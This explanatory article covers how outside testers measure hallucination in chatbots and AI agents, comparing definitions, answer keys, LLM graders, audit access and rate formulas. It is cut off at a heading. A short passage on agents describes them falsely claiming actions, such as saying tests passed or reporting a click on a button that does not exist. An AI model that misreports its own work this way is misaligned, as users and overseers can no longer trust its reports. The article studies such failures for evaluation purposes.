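# Measuring hallucination in AI agents from outside: third-party tests and the test sets they need

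## What a hallucination rate measures

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the system's own stated evidence. A hallucination rate is the share of a system's answers to a particular set of questions, or of the individual statements in those answers, that are hallucinations.

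In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None abstained, which in testing means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing.

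Abstention matters because a model that abstains can be right less often without being wrong more often. The same researchers ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and scored the replies once by accuracy and once with a point off for each error. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers. GPT-5 was right more often than Claude Opus 4.5 (49 percent of the questions against 37 percent), but it was also wrong more often (about 44 percent against about 30 percent), because Claude abstained on roughly a third of the questions and GPT-5 on roughly 7 percent. The researchers used default settings and do not offer this as a controlled comparison of the models. Still, using accuracy to rank these two by hallucination rate would have put them in the wrong order.

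The definition also covers only what a system "presents as fact", so the invented people in a short story are not hallucinations. Similarly, "probably in autumn" is a different claim from "on 30 September", and a tester who treats them as the same will penalize a system for hedging.

### True of the world, or supported by a source

Tests often mix the two parts of the definition, which are whether a statement is true and whether a given source supports it. Testers call the second part grounding.

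A hypothetical museum opened in 1913, but its visitor leaflet misprints the year as 1931. The architect was Ellen Marsh, whom the leaflet doesn't mention. A tester gives a chatbot the leaflet and asks about the building.

| Statement in the answer | True of the world? | Supported by the leaflet? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1913 | Yes | No, the leaflet contradicts it |
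| Ellen Marsh designed it | Yes | No, the leaflet has nothing on this |
| It opened in 1926 | No | No |

Only the last row is an error on both counts. Whether the first three are errors depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what it says, mistakes included, and correcting a mistake without telling them could do real damage. Someone planning the museum's centenary needs the correct year, 1913.

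FACTS Grounding, a Google test, uses prompts that pair a document with a request and an instruction to use only that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). A response passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support, so a single fact from outside them fails it, even if that fact is true. The answer "1913" is therefore wrong on this test, whereas "1931" is wrong on a test of general knowledge.

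Systems that do well on one kind of question may not do well on the other. Google later put its grounding test into a larger suite with a closed-book quiz on facts found in Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for fifteen models. OpenAI's o3 passed 36.2 percent of the grounding items and 57.1 percent of the quiz, while Claude 4.5 Opus passed 62.1 percent and 30.6 percent. The margins of error are two to three points, so chance does not explain the reversal. Both scores are accuracies, though, so Claude's 30.6 percent on the quiz does not separate wrong answers from abstentions.

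Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" should mean output that is unfaithful to a source or output that is false. The term in its present sense began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and spread from there to false statements in general. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, aims to separate the two meanings again. It reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data, and treats truth as a separate matter. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer was false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but under the *HalluLens* definition it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data.

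The definition usefully separates causes, since new information can correct an outdated model but not one that fabricates. It is awkward for outside testers, though, because they can rarely inspect training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia, and for questions beyond the data, they ask about things they made up. A tester can usually check an answer against the world and the supplied source, and a user who books a trip based on a false answer is no better off if that answer was once true.

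*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) takes a more conciliatory view, which is probably more useful for interpreting other people's tests. It argues that every definition assumes a reference world that settles what is true, a view of that world given to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. In its example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. A model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the actual world. Both verdicts are valid, but a tester needs to fix the rule before giving either.

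They count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false in the reference world, and they label a claim "unknown" if nobody can settle it. The definition at the top of this section is wider because it also includes statements that the system's cited evidence does not support, such as the line about Ellen Marsh if the chatbot credits it to the leaflet.

### What an agent adds

An agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and calls tools such as web search, a database or a program that runs code, whereas a simple chatbot produces one reply to one message. The model writes a plan and a tool call, then ordinary software executes the call and adds the output to the text the model uses to produce its next step. This may repeat dozens of times before the model writes a final report. The full record of plans, calls, outputs and report is called the agent's trajectory.

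False statements can therefore enter at many more points. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) stresses that errors can begin in the middle of a run and accumulate. Suppose an agent comparing suppliers misreads a price of 1,200 as 12,000 at its second step. Even if every later step is faultless, the recommendation will still be wrong. A tester who reads only the recommendation will record one error and can't tell where it came from.

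*HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to the work of Liu and colleagues, places about a dozen models in artificial environments whose true state is fully recorded and asks them questions about those environments. The best models made almost no errors about information directly in front of them, but they still made errors about things they had observed earlier and about what would follow from an event.

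Agents also make factual claims about their own actions, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed." General reference sources can't verify such a claim. The only evidence is whether the trajectory contains a test run with that result. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The model's output describes a click on "Submit". In this case, the page itself is the reference world for checking the output.

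They distinguish this from bad planning, where the agent has the facts right but acts unwisely on them. Lin and colleagues use a broader definition, counting "fictitious or erroneous operations" of many kinds as agent hallucinations. That is reasonable for a survey of things that go wrong, but a rate that includes poor plans partly measures task failure and can't be compared with a rate of false statements.

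### The five parts of a test

Every hallucination test consists of a system to be tested, test items, an answer key, a grader and a formula for the rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a question short enough to follow through all five parts.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, through DeepSeek's own app on 11 May 2025. All of these details belong in the description of the system tested. "System" here means the exact model version together with its settings, instructions and tools, because the same model could look the answer up with web search switched on.

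The test item was "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." A test item is the question plus whatever a grader needs to judge the response. The second sentence of the prompt allows the model to abstain and sets the answer's format.

The answer key is the set of reference answers or facts, in this case one date. Kalai is the paper's first author, so this key is very reliable. The paper reveals only that the date falls in autumn, but that is enough to grade the answers here.

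The grader is the person or program that labels each response. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", which are all wrong because the correct date is in autumn. With a fixed date format, a program could grade the responses by comparing their characters with the correct answer. Without one, it would have to recognise "3 July" and "03-07" as the same answer, and an American reader might take "03-07" for 7 March.

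Finally, the rate depends on the formula. Three wrong answers in three attempts give a rate of 100 percent. If one attempt had instead produced "I don't know", the rate would be 67 percent of all attempts, but still 100 percent of the attempts that gave a date. Both formulas are defensible, but a headline rate is close to meaningless if readers aren't told which one was used.

Real tests have hundreds or thousands of items, and with agents the grader may have to work through a long trajectory for each, but they have the same parts as the birthday example. Changing any of these parts can change the rate, even if the underlying model stays the same.

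### Why outsiders measure

Developers test their own systems and publish the results. They also choose which tests to run, how to word the instructions and which tools to switch on, and these choices change the scores a lot. In the SimpleQA experiment of 2026, Kalai and colleagues also ran the questions with an added line that explained the scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37 to 46 percent correct, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 71. Both versions of the test were proper, but the gap between the two models was 34 points without the added line and 25 with it.

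Google's FACTS suite shows a milder form of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own model, came first with an average of 68.8 across four components that Google chose and weighted equally. On grounding alone, it comes fourth, narrowly behind GPT-5 and two older Gemini models. Its first place is not evidence of cheating. Google published some of the questions, kept the rest private to guard against overfitting, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor on grounding.

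A hospital or law firm choosing between two systems needs both tested on the same questions, under the same conditions, with the same grader. Results that two developers announce separately are comparable only if the developers happened to test in the same way. The public has a similar interest in such comparisons but less power to request them. Third-party evaluation, meaning a test by someone who neither built nor deployed the system, can provide them, but it does not guarantee a good test. University groups, companies, journalists and government institutes run such tests, often with less access than the developer has, and they face the same technical difficulties as developers.

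### Three difficulties that recur

Answer keys can be wrong. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, an older, widely used set of questions built around popular misconceptions. When the reference answer is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked as hallucinating. Keys can also be incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a failed match may only mean that the list of accepted answers is missing a valid one, so a mismatch does not by itself establish a hallucination.

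Some questions cannot have a single answer key. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, but a request for a biography has countless acceptable ones, and each may contain dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues note that one can count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that it would be natural to recognise degrees. Under the any-falsehood rule, a biography with one wrong date among forty facts scores the same as one that is mostly invented. Checking every claim would separate the two, but it takes far more labour and requires a decision about what counts as one claim.

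Graders also make mistakes, including LLM judges, the language models that now do much of the grading. Before launching FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues compared three judge models of that time with human labels on about 400 responses, some 13 percent of which were not fully grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed about 94 percent of the ungrounded responses but still agreed with the humans on 85 percent of all responses, because most were grounded. A judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. With the best of seven prompts, GPT-4o still passed about a third of the ungrounded responses and failed about one in six of the grounded ones.

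## Who tests from outside, and with what access

The company that runs an AI product can invite an outside tester and give it access to the system, or a tester can use the public product without an invitation, like any other user. Whether the tester was invited determines much about the test before anyone writes a test item, including whether the public will ever see a result.

### Tests by invitation

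The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a large trial of commissioned testing in February 2025. The trial, called the Global AI Assurance Pilot, matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport's virtual concierge, a program that summarises medical reports and one that drafts emails for a bank's wealth managers. The rules required every test to be a third-party evaluation and to cover the whole application, not only the model inside it.

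Deployers decided what to test, starting with the risks that worried them most. Inaccuracy, which the foundation grouped with incompleteness and lack of robustness, was a priority for 15 of the 17 applications. Testers rarely checked accuracy with ready-made benchmarks, which they used mainly for general risks such as toxic content or data leaks. No public benchmark has questions about the internal documents a bank's question-answering bot draws on, for example, so testers wrote test items for the particular application or simulated unusual requests. Participants named finding or producing suitable test data as a difficulty for 13 of the 17 applications, and most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases.

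The foundation reports that confidentiality, privacy and security rules caused problems even for invited testers in five cases, limiting their access to test data, system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives its model) or the application itself. In four cases, testers lacked a detailed record of the steps inside the application.

The medical summariser at Changi General Hospital shows why those steps are worth having. It extracts key facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up checks based on clinical guidelines. Softserve, the testing firm, compared the final output with an expert's answer and added two checks. It compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, and it ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. When the final recommendation is wrong, the application probably misread the reports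 if the extracted facts are also wrong, but misapplied the guideline if they are right. Ordinary scripts did both added checks, so the test relied less on LLM judges, which most of the pilot's testers used as graders.

The pilot provides no error rates, because IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how people test and did not seek the results. For instance, the testers of the bank's email drafter measured accuracy with a "hallucination and contradiction rate", but the organisers never asked what the rate was. Several deployers took part anonymously, and some testers were wary of revealing their methods. The pilot is still good evidence of how firms tested such applications in 2025.

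### An airline's search assistant, step by step

IMDA also partnered with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro to test the search assistant on the airline's public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* explains the method in enough detail to follow.

When a traveller types a question, one model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software uses those numbers and keyword matching to find relevant documents in the airline's own databases, not on the web. A language model then writes an answer from those documents. This common design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

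The partners first listed five risks: inaccuracy, toxic output, bias, privacy violations and manipulation by hostile users. They concluded that inaccuracy remained a key concern despite the airline's existing safeguards. Wrong information about travel requirements, for example, could cost the airline money or damage its reputation.

For the test set, the airline supplied the questions from its internal tests, along with the correct answers and the documents that contain them. Resaro reworded these questions with synonyms and misspellings to produce about a third of the final 2,800. An LLM-based program generated the other two-thirds, including the answers. Reusing the deployer's material saves a lot of work, but the airline had already used its internal tests to find and fix the assistant's faults. The assistant therefore probably scored higher on the reworded questions than it would have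 on new ones.

Resaro graded the responses in two stages. In the first, a language model split every response and every reference answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge compared the two lists. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the response. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

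Suppose the reference answer is that travellers need a visa and a passport valid for at least six months. The assistant gives both facts and adds that the visa costs $30. Its recall is 2 out of 2, or 1. Its precision is 2 out of 3, or 0.67, and its F1 score is 0.8. The fee may well be correct, but it lowers precision because the reference answer leaves it out, so low precision is a reason to look for hallucinations rather than a count of them.

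The second stage looks for the cause, using measures taken inside the application.

| Measure | What the tester compares | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The response's claims with the retrieved documents | The model added unsupported material |
| Retrieval precision | The retrieved documents with those the question needs | The search returned irrelevant documents |
| Retrieval recall | The documents the question needs with those retrieved | The search missed something |

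If the $30 fee appears in a retrieved document, the assistant reported what it found, and the fault, if there is one, is in the search, the document or an overly short reference answer. If no retrieved document contains the fee, the model either invented it or recalled it from training. Only a tester with access to the retrieved documents can tell these cases apart.

Resaro ran both stages on questions with and without the rewording, to see how well the assistant handled untidy typing. It published the method but not the scores. The recall of 0.95 in its write-up is only an example of how to read such a number. Resaro also set no pass mark, leaving each organisation to choose one according to its tolerance for error. Its suggested improvements for future tests include giving critical claims more weight than trivial ones and putting each question to the assistant several times. The airline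 can use the results to improve its assistant, but passengers can't tell from the write-up how far to trust the assistant.

### Audits of the public product

Uninvited auditors have the opposite problem. They can publish whatever they find, but they find only what the product shows to everyone.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking charity plans to continue for a year. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. It scored the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which covers balance on questions that matter to democracy. Factuality and timeliness are most relevant to hallucination, since an old figure presented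 as current is a false statement.

The chatbots tested were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark. They were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. They did less well when a policy or figure had recently changed, and they sometimes gave one UK nation's rule as if it applied in all four. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Asked for the year of that last win, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

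The football answer would have passed or failed a one-off test depending on the day. Daily testing reveals this instability, but seventy answers about one trophy cover only one topic, and 22 questions are too few to represent everything people ask a chatbot.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a wider audit with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC drew 30 shared questions from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not try to trick the assistants. The broadcasters put the questions to the free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then graded 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had produced them.

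They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the responses. That figure combines accuracy with sourcing, missing context, opinion presented as fact, and editorial comment that the assistant added to a broadcaster's reporting, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20 percent, a figure that includes misquotations. Sourcing was the largest category at 31 percent. It includes responses that gave no sources, so an entirely true answer without links could count.

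The distinction changes the ranking. The last column below uses the EBU's counts for its general accuracy question. A separate question covers direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy, quotations aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

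Gemini has by far the worst record in the first column and the best in the last. When misquotations are included again, all four assistants fall between 18 and 22 percent. Someone who used the 45 percent headline figure and its breakdown to choose the assistant that states the fewest falsehoods would have ruled out Gemini, mostly for citing sources poorly. Poor citation is a different failure from stating falsehoods, though it matters a great deal to broadcasters and to anyone who wants to check an answer.

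The EBU chose free versions and default settings to reproduce what most people experience, but each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites also lifted the blocks while they collected responses. Ordinary users in the same weeks may therefore have received answers based on poorer sources.

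The graders also had a stake in the outcome. They were judging, among other things, how the assistants handled their own employers' journalism, and publishers fear losing readers to AI answers. The EBU (2025) announced in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. This stake doesn't make the findings wrong. The project gave the journalists written definitions and examples, and local teams checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence behind it. But concealing the assistants' names could only prevent graders from favouring one assistant over another, not from being hard on all four.

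### When a vendor withholds access

An uninvited auditor also needs access to the product. Some of the most consequential AI tools are not openly available, because vendors sell them by subscription to professionals.

In the best-known case, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested AI tools that find and summarise case law. They wanted to include the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, but the company refused them access, so they tested another of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, alongside a tool from its rival LexisNexis. When the first version of the study appeared, Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had picked the wrong product for the job, and then gave them access to the Westlaw tool. That tool hallucinated on about a third of the queries, roughly twice as often as either of the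 others.

These tools have since changed, so the numbers are out of date, but the case still shows how refusing access can affect a comparison. The vendor kept its main product out of the first test and gained grounds to criticise the substitute. The missing result came out only because of the public dispute. Vendors that expect to do well have more reason to let testers in, so a ranking that includes only willing participants may overstate how well the whole market performs.

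### What each arrangement allows

Besides working on commission or using the public app, testers can use the application programming interface (API) that many developers offer. An API lets a tester's software send prompts directly to a model and save the replies, which is much faster than typing questions into an app. Anyone with an account can use it, and vendors' invited testers often do too.

| | Commissioned test | Audit through the public app | Audit through a public API |
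|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Answers, plus retrieved documents and logs if the deployer agrees | Answers and any links shown | Answers and any other data the API returns |
| Who pays | Usually the deployer | The tester or its funders | The tester or its funders |
| Who may publish | Whoever the contract allows | The tester | The tester |
| Can the product change mid-test? | Yes, unless the deployer keeps a fixed copy | Yes, often without notice | Yes, unless the tester can select a fixed version |
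| Do users get the same system? | Yes, if the test copy matches the live one | Yes, for the same type of account and settings | Not necessarily |

Without logs, an auditor sometimes has to infer how an error arose. On 4 August Gemini told Full Fact that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers worked out that this was the total on 1 August, 14,526, minus July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was right, but the total included arrivals on 1 August. They could reconstruct the mistake only because both inputs were public. An auditor could not trace a wrong summary of a private document this way, and the case for obtaining logs is even stronger with agents.

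A testing firm that hopes for another commission has a reason to go easy on the client, and the client usually decides which risks to examine. Uninvited auditors have no client to please, but they tend to have causes or products of their own to promote, as the broadcasters' campaign shows. They also have to find people to do the work, which can take many hours. Many tests in the Singapore pilot needed 50 to 100 hours of work, though spending on infrastructure and models appears to have been small. The EBU study involved 271 journalists, whose feedback suggests that checking a single response could take several hours.

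Public products may also change faster than auditors can publish. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected their responses, but by 16 October 2025, five days before the EBU published, it ran on a version of GPT-5. Differences between the versions tested also complicate claims of progress. In the BBC's tests, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in the first round, in December 2024, to 37 percent in the second. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the improvement could be larger than it looks if the paid versions were better. The questions also changed between rounds, which could explain part of the improvement.

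A tester can't fully solve this by repeating the test. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that someone who repeats its chatbot audits may get different results because new reporting appears online, companies adjust their models, and answers can vary with subscription, location, language and earlier conversation. It regards such variation as evidence of how chatbots evolve, not of a flawed audit. That is fair, but it also means that nobody can verify an old result by running the test again, so the auditor has to save the answers, with the date and the type of account.

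### The app and the API may behave differently

The company behind a consumer chatbot adds its own system prompt, decides when the model may search the web, and may route different questions to different models. An API user may get none of this or have to switch it on. The same question can therefore produce different answers in the chatbot and through the API, even on the same day.

In February 2026, before Full Fact launched its benchmark, its reporters began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, all through APIs, about the claims they were investigating. They asked once just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. In one, Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

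Google objected that the testers had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that few people use. It said that when it put the same claims to Gemini through the website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also pointed out that an API test did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience. It added that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, and that using the image or video files themselves might have given different results.

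Google's retest is inconclusive. It took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online for a chatbot to find. In Full Fact's second round of questions, chatbots often corrected their errors once a fact-check was available. The retest also differed in access route and possibly in model, and any of these differences could explain the better answers. The complaint about old models is partly justified, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an earlier generation, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors.

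OpenAI's point about links is more interesting. If a model could not open the post, it was judging a picture it had never seen, and the test would be a poor measure of how well it recognises fake images. The model still should not have called the picture genuine, because it would have had no basis for doing so.

To measure how much results differ between the app and the API, a tester would have to ask both the same questions at the same time, repeat this many times, and use the same model and search settings where possible. Full Fact could not have matched the models exactly, because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps. Until someone does this comparison for a given product, an API result describes only the model as the tester configured it, and we can only guess whether it applies to the app.

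### Whether to name the chatbots

An auditor who is free to publish still has to decide how much to reveal. NewsGuard, which tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating online, published only the combined result for all the chatbots for its first year of audits. Its prompts imitate an innocent user, a user who already assumes the claim is true, and a malicious user who wants help spreading it. The rates measure how chatbots handle known falsehoods under some pressure, so they should not be treated as error rates in everyday use.

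NewsGuard defends this practice in its FAQ by arguing that the whole industry shares the problem. It says that every chatbot it tested had repeated false claims, and that individual scores would draw attention to the worst performer and away from the flaws all the chatbots share. It compares this to social media, where it believes blaming one platform at a time distracted people from incentives common to all of them.

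In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) published scores for ten named chatbots and gave a different explanation for having kept earlier results anonymous. Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, said it had done so "to encourage collaboration with the platforms", but that the stakes had grown too high. NewsGuard added that after a year of audits it had enough data on individual companies to draw conclusions about them.

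The last reason, waiting for more data before ranking anyone, is the best one. Ten false claims in three wordings make 30 prompts, so one different answer would move a chatbot's score by more than three percentage points. The wish to collaborate is harder to weigh, because NewsGuard's data is also used to fine-tune AI models and provide guardrails for them, so the companies it audits are potential customers. The argument that the problem is shared seems to support publishing each chatbot's score. A table in which every chatbot scores poorly would show that the problem is industry-wide, whereas an average of 35 percent could also come from a few terrible chatbots and several good ones.

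Averages also hide changes in individual chatbots. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of NewsGuard's prompts that produced a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, while the share that produced either a false claim or a refusal to answer fell from 49 to 35 percent, because the chatbots had stopped refusing. Only individual scores can show which chatbots refused less and made more false claims. The January summary of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) again gives only an average, more than 28 percent. DeepSeek had joined the list in the meantime, and the two averages alone can't show whether the drop from 35 percent came from better chatbots, a different mix of chatbots or an easier batch of claims.

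By contrast, the start-up Forum AI named all four of the chatbots it tested on news questions in May 2026. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude has the highest average score for source quality, yet 41 percent of its answers contain at least one false claim, compared with 25 percent for Gemini. A combined score would have hidden this mismatch, which is useful to know for anyone who treats good citations as a sign of a correct answer.

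Naming a vendor also gives it a reason to contest the result, and a good audit should make that possible. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by asking to review the underlying data. The request was reasonable because Forum AI had graded the answers with its own AI model, and without the data a vendor can't tell its chatbot's errors from the grader's. NewsGuard gives researchers sample claims and prompts on request. Full Fact went further and printed its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, so any company that disputes a verdict can check them.

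## Choosing what counts as an error and computing the rate

A tester sorts the model's answers into right, wrong and in-between, then divides one count by another to get an error rate. Depending on the divisor, the same answers can give a correctly calculated rate of 22 percent or 69 percent.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes several measures computed from one set of answers to its AA-Omniscience test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, without web search or other tools, on 6,000 short questions that a program had written from authoritative sources. A grading model gave each answer one of four labels. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.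 A reply that the model isn't certain of the value is labelled "not attempted".

Another tester might define two of these labels differently. The researchers count "25" as neither right nor wrong because the question specified a decimal place, though it would be a good answer for many purposes. They use "not attempted" only when a reply contains no answer at all, so "Probably 28.0, but check a reference table" would seem to count as incorrect, just like a plain "28.0", even though the model did not present it as fact.

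### One set of answers, five measures

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. These four counts add up to the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$ | How often a question gets a right answer |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | $\frac{i}{c+p+i+a}$ | How often a question gets a wrong answer |
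| Wrong answers, share of attempts | $\frac{i}{c+p+i}$ | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | $\frac{i}{p+i+a}$ | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly |
| Omniscience Index | $100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$ | Right answers minus wrong ones, from −100 to 100 |

The hallucination rate has the least intuitive denominator, because it leaves out every question the model got right. Jackson and colleagues chose it to isolate what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model with little knowledge can still get a low rate by abstaining.

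In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent. It gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the 61 percent of questions it did not answer correctly, which is about 49 percent of all questions. Its index is 39 minus 49, or about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. By the same arithmetic, it gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions and had an index of about −6.

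The next table adds two more models and calculates the missing measures in the same way. The fourth column leaves out partial answers, so it slightly overstates the share of attempts that were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | 0 |
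| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. On that measure it is level with GPT-5, since the two-point gap is within the rounding of the published figures. Someone who sees only Haiku's answers has no reason to trust them more than GPT-5's. Haiku's abstentions are more useful in a system that can act on them, and Jackson and colleagues suggest using models of this type where software can pass the unanswered question to a search tool.

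All five measures count whole answers, not the separate claims inside a long one.

### The most accurate model and its 69 percent

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become so easy they no longer separated the models. It then added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also renamed the index the Net Score, and it warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

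Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a Net Score of 46, according to the test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the Net Score from the accuracy shows that it answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32 percent of questions it did not answer correctly, which is 22 out of 32, or about 69 percent (rounding in the published scores allows anything from 65 to 73). Reading that rate as the share of all questions the model gets wrong would overstate its errors about threefold.

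The rate is still useful for comparing what models do when they can't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best Net Score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those two numbers imply that it answers about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly. Compared with Fable 5.1, its share of right answers is nine points lower and its share of wrong answers is seventeen points lower. Both models answer most of the questions correctly, but on the rest Carbon usually abstains, while Fable usually gives a wrong answer.

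A small denominator also makes the rate sensitive to small changes, and the rate can get worse even when the model improves. Fable 5.1 left about 10 percent of the questions unanswered or partly answered. If an update taught it the right answers to half of those and changed nothing else, it would make as many false statements as before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22 out of 32 (69 percent) to 22 out of 27 (81 percent).

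The treatment of partial answers has a disproportionate effect on the hallucination rate for the same reason. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on the original questions at the start of September, the model attempted 93.4 percent of them, and its accuracy was 67.2 percent and its hallucination rate 72.6 percent. These figures imply that about 24 percent of its answers were wrong and a little over 2 percent were partial. If a stricter tester counted the partial answers as wrong, the share of all questions answered wrongly would rise by only two points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 73 to 80 percent. The company describes the 72.6 percent as the share of missed questions that the model "attempted", but partial answers are also attempts, and including them would make the figure 80 percent.

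In the same September results, Fable 5.1's accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of its predecessor, Fable 5. By the same arithmetic, the share of questions it answered wrongly was also about 1.8 points higher, so the index did not change. A buyer who looked only at the index would see no change, one who looked only at accuracy would see progress, and one who looked only at the hallucination rate, which rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent, would conclude that the model had become much worse.

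A quoted rate needs a date as well as a version number, because the grader can change while the version number stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience, two months before it introduced the new questions.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

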